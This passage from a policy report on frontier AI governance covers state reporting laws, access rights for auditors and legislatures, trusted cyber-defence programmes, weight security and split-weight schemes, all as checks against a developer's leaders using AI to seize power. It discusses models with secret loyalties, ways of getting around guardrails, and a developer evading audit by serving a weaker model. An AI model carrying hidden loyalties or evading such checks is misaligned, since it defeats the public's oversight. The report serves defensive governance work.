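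Incident-reporting rules would also miss most private misuse. Goodwin (2025) explains that in California, unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. A secret copy that hasn't hurt anyone wouldn't qualify. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and, according to Davis Polk, 72 hours in New York.

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another written schedule. The state thus learns something about models that the public can't use. But the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, this definition could miss a bloodless power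 grab.

The public and the state depend heavily on what the company writes. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers have to explain the redactions, but they could give a short explanation such as "cybersecurity" whether the redacted text describes a password system or reveals that nothing limits the chief executive.

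New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the state's financial regulator will have broad power to write and enforce rules. The regulator has almost a decade of experience regulating cybersecurity, so it may be well placed to ask who inside a company can override its controls.

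The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but its chapter on safety and security spells out what the EU's AI Act requires of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it must set a security goal that accounts for insiders and report to the European Commission's AI Office. Williams and Freund think these reports and California's quarterly ones require broadly the same information as Anthropic's risk reports. The act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so a developer's obligations for a model it keeps in-house are less clear.

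In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment research institute, Ziosi (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving the government the means to check them. The second part is less developed, and Ziosi says that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

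### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a federal law that would go considerably further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its main elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block internal training and use as well as public releases.
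- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators with "roughly employee-like access".
- A much stronger new model might have to wait before it could help to build its successors.
- The law would also limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei would combine this oversight with strong protection for weights and research secrets. He favors a law because, he argues, voluntary promises fail if even one company breaks them.

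The embedded evaluators are the most important safeguard against misuse by a company's own leaders. The tests would look for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security, but a model could pass all of them and still give excellent political advice to a chief executive who wanted to take over a country. The evaluators might at least notice that the chief executive was using thousands of copies of the model every night. They could also stay when the company's leaders no longer wanted them there, because they would have a legal right to do so.

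The power to block internal use would restrain executives too, but it would give the government a great deal of influence. A president could threaten to block a company's next model unless it did him or her a favour. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Forethought also proposes sharing sensitive information with legislators from every major party, so that the president's officials aren't the only people in government who know what a model can do.

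Congress may not pass any of this soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Embedded evaluators may have the best chance, since Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has already called for similar steps across the industry.

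## Can developers keep weights secure and still share what the models can do?

Developers can do both, because people can use a model without having a copy of its weights, as most customers of AI companies already do. But the developer can end their access at any time, so it gives up little power by sharing a model this way. Access that the developer can't withdraw at will is harder to provide without also making the weights easier to steal.

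### Using a model without holding it

Under structured access, a user's request goes to the developer's servers, where software checks the account and looks for signs of danger. The model writes an answer, a second filter may check it, and the server sends it back and keeps a record. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued for this arrangement when AI researchers were mostly debating which code and models to publish. Shevlane argued that AI software is also a tool that people can use without full access to it, so a developer can hold back dangerous abilities and still offer safe ones. This works best through the cloud, because a developer has much less control over software on someone else's computer.

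A developer that shares a model without releasing its weights can refuse requests, alter the model, watch how people use it and withdraw it. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses such control over that copy.

These powers are useful against criminals, but a developer could also misuse them. It could refuse an auditor's questions about hidden loyalties, secretly give an opposition party a weaker model, read a journalist's searches, or close the account of an official investigating it. Structured access therefore protects the public much better from dangerous users than from a dangerous developer.

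### Who should get which capabilities

Forethought wants developers to share most AI capabilities with everyone, and to share the dangerous ones with several trusted parties while others monitor how those parties use them. It proposes different rules for the four kinds of capability most useful for seizing power.

| Capability | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing development and use | Wide access would spread weapons, but a single unchecked user could build a private force |
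| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, especially at AI companies and in the military, then a wider group | Defenders can repair the systems that a plotter would want to break into |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors | They could detect secret loyalties that nobody else would have the skill to find |
| Political and other strategy | Usually everyone | It is mostly beneficial, and wide access stops one side from gaining an overwhelming advantage |

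If some strategic abilities turn out to be too disruptive to release to the public, Forethought would still share them with the developer's staff and board, auditors, every political party and foreign governments. It also wants several groups to monitor defensive hacking, because someone who finds a flaw might exploit it instead of reporting it.

One model may have all four abilities, which makes it hard to share them separately. A developer that wants to give a political party strategic advice without hacking help has to block the hacking requests. Companies already try to do this, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Harmful strategic advice is harder to block, because a plan to win over army officers may look much like a plan to win over voters. Sharing a model for AI research is also difficult, because thousands of employees may need it and any of them could leak what they learn from it.

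Forethought warns that barring everyone from using a dangerous capability works only if nobody can get around the model's guardrails. If a chief executive can get around them, the chief executive alone can use the capability.

### Does each extra user make things safer?

Forethought argues that sharing dangerous capabilities with a few independent, monitored users can make a coup much harder while adding little risk of proliferation. Each new user could still leak something, so the benefit has to outweigh that risk.

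Suppose the developer's leaders have a chance *a* each year of seriously abusing a model that only they can use. Each outside institution with access has an independent chance *d* of stopping them. Adding the *n*th institution then reduces the yearly risk of abuse by

*ad*(1 − *d*)^(*n* − 1)

The table uses invented values of 2% for *a* and 25% for *d*.

| Institution added | Reduction in yearly risk, in percentage points |
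|---|---|
| First | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.38 |
| Fourth | 0.21 |
| Sixth | 0.12 |
| Seventh | 0.09 |

Now suppose that each institution has a 1% chance per year of misusing its access or leaking what it gets, and that this would do a tenth as much harm as abuse by the leaders. Each institution adds the equivalent of 0.10 points of risk, so the first six are worth adding and the seventh isn't. If each institution held a copy of the weights instead, and a leak were as harmful as abuse by the leaders, each would add a full point of risk, and even the first would do more harm than good.

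Forethought's claim is therefore plausible for users but much weaker for holders of copies, because a thief can use an institution's stolen password only until the developer notices but keeps stolen weights permanently. For hacking, a leak may do more than a tenth as much harm as abuse by the leaders, because a list of flaws in a power grid could do enormous damage. If it did half as much, the first institution would only break even.

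The institutions also aren't fully independent, because they all rely on the developer's servers. If there is a 40% chance that a determined leader could cut them all off at once, each institution's benefit falls by 40% and only the first four are worth adding. The risk of abuse could never fall below 0.8% a year, however many institutions had access. Making access hard to withdraw may therefore do more good than adding institutions.

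### Rights for auditors, legislatures and courts

A law could require a developer to give certain public institutions access to its best models. Auditors would look for secret loyalties, a legislature's technical staff would check claims by ministers and companies, and court-appointed experts could test disputed evidence. Forethought recommends access for auditors, the executive and the legislature, and wants courts and legislative committees to help oversee any centralised project.

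Voluntary access for auditors is the most advanced of these, since Anthropic has already admitted embedded evaluators. Auditors will probably need more than an ordinary account. RUSI expects outside evaluators to need more access to help developers find weaknesses as models become more sophisticated. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions. The safety laws in California and New York mainly give the public and officials documents, which don't much help a legislator who suspects a document is wrong.

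Gekker and colleagues suggest modelling security assessments on America's nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor. They would protect trade secrets by using cleared assessors and disclosing sensitive material in stages, but wouldn't let secrecy limit what assessors may examine at high-risk developers.

The main objection is that legislatures and courts are poor places to keep secrets. A parliamentary office may have a few technical staff, an old computer system and political enemies who want to read its files. The office could work from a secure room at the developer's premises, but the developer would then know when the office's staff visited and perhaps what they asked. A room run by an independent auditor would avoid some of this.

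### Trusted access for defenders

Companies have gone furthest in sharing their models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first participants in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which range from open-source security teams to large companies. The programme gives users more access as OpenAI gains reason to trust them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI promises to use objective criteria for access, including identity checks, and to make advanced abilities available to legitimate users, large and small. OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model, to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

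Anthropic started with two separate programs, Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that the latter would have three tiers. Security teams can apply for the tier that suits their work, and every tier includes Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocks on hacking requests. The public versions of these models block most cybersecurity work, including some that is harmless.

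Open applications are better than a list of partners chosen by the developer. A small water company can at least apply, and if the criteria are clear, it can tell whether the developer treated it fairly. But the developer writes the criteria and can change them. The programmes are also meant for people who defend computer systems, so a newspaper investigating the developer might qualify to check its own network for flaws, but probably not to test whether the model has a hidden loyalty.

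In the summer of 2026, the US government took over some decisions about who could use new AI models. In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI called this temporary and said it shouldn't become "the long-term default". In July, CNBC's sources said the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a shift of power from the technology companies to the government.

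The change moved the discretion but did not remove it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that companies were competing to join the government's "trusted partner" programme although nobody had explained the membership rules to outsiders. An official who controls a secret list can reward friends and punish critics as easily as a chief executive can. Published criteria would help if rejected applicants could appeal to someone independent of both the company and the White House.

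### Publishing the weights later, or in tiers

A developer could also publish its weights after a delay, once defenders have fixed the worst flaws or rivals have released equally dangerous models. Everyone would eventually get a copy that the developer couldn't switch off.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, would base release on demonstrated safety, so a model might wait a month or never come out. They note that no common standard exists, and one company may freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Toh and Jain propose three tiers:

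1. Models for learning are deliberately limited in ability, and anyone may download them.
2. Models for research and business are more capable. Some are open, while others require registration or a restricted download.
3. Frontier models stay on controlled servers, and only vetted organisations may use them.

Toh and Jain assign a model to a tier by its capability, its autonomy, the harm possible in its field, and its purpose and safety record. If these point to different tiers, the highest one applies. An education company therefore couldn't get an extremely capable hacking model into the first tier by calling it a teaching aid.

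The main objection to any release of weights is that nobody can reverse it. Safety tests on the original model are also weak evidence about the altered versions that users make from it. Restricting who can download the weights reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because one careless recipient can make them public. If 50 laboratories each had a 1% chance per year of leaking their copy, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be about 40%.

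Delay also makes release less useful as a check on power. If a developer publishes a model after open rivals have caught up, the release adds little danger but gives the public little that it didn't already have. Meanwhile, the developer's staff may be using a much better model. Late publication helps research and customers who fear losing their supplier, but it won't do much to restrain a developer that is rapidly pulling ahead.

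### Promises to allied countries

Allied governments want to know that nobody will switch off the models they rely on during a crisis. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) describes countries without frontier models as having to choose between weakness and dependence on foreign systems, and considers joint development as an alternative. Guaranteed access to American models would cost less than joint development.

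In April 2026, CNAS (2026), an American security research institute, advised the United States to tell foreign buyers that sovereignty means "continuity under crisis" rather than control over where the computers are. It argued that American companies could offer more resilient services than most suppliers in the buyers' own countries. Two months later, the US export order cut those buyers off from Anthropic's two newest models. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes this as the first time the United States had enforced export controls against the use of a running model. International access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, with tighter guardrails.

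The same paper recommends that allies negotiate supply assurances like the ones countries use for energy and defence equipment. These would include published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if the supplier breaks the agreement. An ally might have to offer something in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

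Even allies may not believe promises of continued access. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Compensation would do little for a country whose hospitals were under attack on the day its models stopped working. A guarantee would be more convincing if the model ran on computers the ally controlled, but the ally would have to be prevented from copying the weights.

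### Hardware that runs a model but won't release it

Some chips can already run a model inside a protected area meant to keep the weights hidden from the people operating the computer, a technique called confidential computing. The chip also produces a signed statement of what software it is running, so a distant developer can check the machine before sending it the key to the encrypted weights. Gekker and colleagues note that a developer can use this technology to run a closed model on hardware it doesn't own. But even the most advanced versions depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights.

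The proposed secure weight module would be much simpler. The weights would go into memory that can be written only once, and the user's questions and the model's answers would stay in a separate area. Fixed circuits would let the model run without anyone being able to read out its weights, and the module would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. Leading firms estimate that protection against tampering by the most capable states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and the whole module is probably several years from production.

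*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader plan, which would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that could enforce agreed rules. A developer could then let another country run its model privately on the sealed chips. The chips would prevent the country from removing the model's safeguards and the developer from revoking access. An ally could use such a model to protect its ministries without an American company or official reading its questions.

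Whether anyone could revoke that access depends on who controls the updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips might stop working unless they receive new software about every three months. If the American government alone signed those updates, it could end access by withholding one. To prevent this, the rules would have to require the ally's consent or list uses that the chips must always allow. The model would also become outdated unless the developer kept supplying new ones.

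The technology has other limits. A chip can't detect whether someone is looking for a flaw to repair it or to exploit it, and private use makes misuse harder for anyone else to notice. Sealing the weights also doesn't prevent distillation, which Gekker and colleagues call an open problem. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that engineers have hardly examined many of the hardware controls that policy proposals rely on.

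Sealed hardware also wouldn't by itself restrain the developer's leaders. The secure weight module runs finished models, so the developer must train them elsewhere first. A chief executive could keep a copy from the training computers unless independent people checked that staff had erased it.

### Splitting the weights among several parties

Several parties can also share control of a model so that none of them can run it alone. *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, an early version of the Intelsat plan, suggested splitting the encrypted weights among the founding countries as one way to limit the spread of technology. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) keeps the idea mainly to stop the United States from taking over the project, and only if it is technically feasible.

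The project would still have to unlock the whole model to run it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. Each participant holds one part of the model and does one part of every calculation, so the full set of weights is never in one place. The parts also keep changing, but the changes cancel out, so the model as a whole works the same.

In a toy example, one participant multiplies a number by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 2, so together they multiply it by 12. An hour later, the first multiplies by 3 and the second by 4, which is still 12 in total. A thief who copied the 6 in the first hour and the 4 in the second would multiply by 24 and get the wrong answer. A real model would use large arrays of numbers, but parts copied at different times would also be incompatible.

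One proposed method splits a model among participants and is meant to let them charge for it without any of them being able to take it away. The method could also limit power. If a company, a court and an ally each held an essential part, none of them could run the model secretly. But any of them could stop it, perhaps in the middle of an emergency, and together they could rebuild the whole model if they all pooled their parts at the same moment. The inventors also consider an attacker who uses what it learns while participating to build an equally good model.

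### Five institutions and one hacking model

Suppose a developer has a model that can find unknown flaws in most software. It secures the weights to roughly SL4, and the law requires it to give five kinds of institutions access to the model.

| Institution | What it may use the model for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditor | Testing the model and the developer's safeguards | Staff learn how to get around the safeguards |
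| Legislature's technical office, overseen by all main parties | Checking official claims and the legislature's own network | A party uses the model against its opponents |
| Experts appointed by a court | Testing evidence in a particular case | Evidence leaks before the trial |
| Electricity grid operators | Finding and repairing flaws in their own systems | An employee sells an unrepaired flaw |
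| An ally's cybersecurity agency | Protecting its government and infrastructure | It uses the model for spying |

None of these users can download the weights. Each may test only systems that it runs or has permission to examine. The developer and an independent body both keep records of access. The grid operators need the most computing time, while the court's experts may need an account for only a few weeks.

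Suppose the legislature's office finds signs that somebody used the model to map the election authority's network. The office asks for the developer's internal records, and the next morning the developer suspends the office's account, citing suspicious activity. If the office had an ordinary contract, the developer might be entitled to end it, and a lawsuit could continue past the election.

A legal duty could work as follows:

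1. The developer may suspend an account immediately, because a thief might really have taken the office's password.
2. It must send its evidence to an independent tribunal within a few hours and tell the other four institutions about the suspension.
3. The office gets a new login in the meantime, and can use it under the auditor's supervision.
4. The suspension ends after 48 hours unless the tribunal extends it.
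5. If the developer still refuses access, the tribunal can fine it and ask a court to order its staff to restore the account.

The other institutions matter most at the second and third steps. The developer can't isolate the office without four other organisations knowing, and those organisations can continue the investigation. But fines won't deter a chief executive who expects to control the courts within a month. To guard against that, the office would need a sealed copy of the model running in a building the developer doesn't control, and the tribunal would need to be able to switch the copy off if a thief got in.

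A developer might also appear to obey the law while secretly giving the office a weaker model. To detect this, the five institutions could hide test problems among their ordinary requests. If the proper model solves 80% of such problems, it should solve about 40 out of 50. It would solve 30 or fewer in only about one in a thousand such tests, so a score of 30 would be good evidence that something had changed. The test fails if the developer can recognise the problems and answer them with its best model.

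The law would also have to cover new models. If it named only the current one, the developer could keep providing that model while its own staff moved to a much better one. The duty should apply to the most capable hacking model that anyone at the company uses. The institutions would also need enough computing time, because ten questions a day wouldn't be enough to defend a power grid.

### Who would enforce access duties?

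Somebody has to decide who qualifies for access and punish developers that refuse to grant it. Toh and Jain consider whether developers, regulators or an independent evaluation body should classify models, and prefer the independent body. They compare an international version of that body with the IETF, which publishes technical standards for the internet. But the IETF can't force anybody to follow its standards, so an access body modelled on it would need a regulator or court to enforce its decisions.

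RAND describes four ways to make developers follow AI security rules, and legislators could use the same machinery for access:

- A regulator could enforce standards on high-risk developers. This is the most direct method, but it gives the regulator's political superiors a lot of influence.
- The government could buy only from developers that meet its conditions. This gives it little hold over a company that can do without government customers.
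- An industry group could certify its members, although those members would include the companies whose critics needed access.
- Companies could regulate themselves with technical help and intelligence from the government. This would probably fail when a company most wanted to keep something to itself.

Forethought favours contracts between governments and developers, because they are fairly easy to arrange and can give each side a veto over especially dangerous projects. A government could also use its contracts to require access for legislators and auditors. But if only the executive could enforce that requirement, a president who had reached an understanding with the developer could ignore it.

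The institutions should therefore be able to go to court themselves. A legislature's office could then demand access even if the president and the developer both opposed it, and an auditor wouldn't have to persuade a minister to act. Judges might still defer to the government if it cited national security, and they often work slowly, while the export order of June 2026 took effect within days. Unless the law requires access to continue while a case is pending, an institution could win only after the crisis is over.
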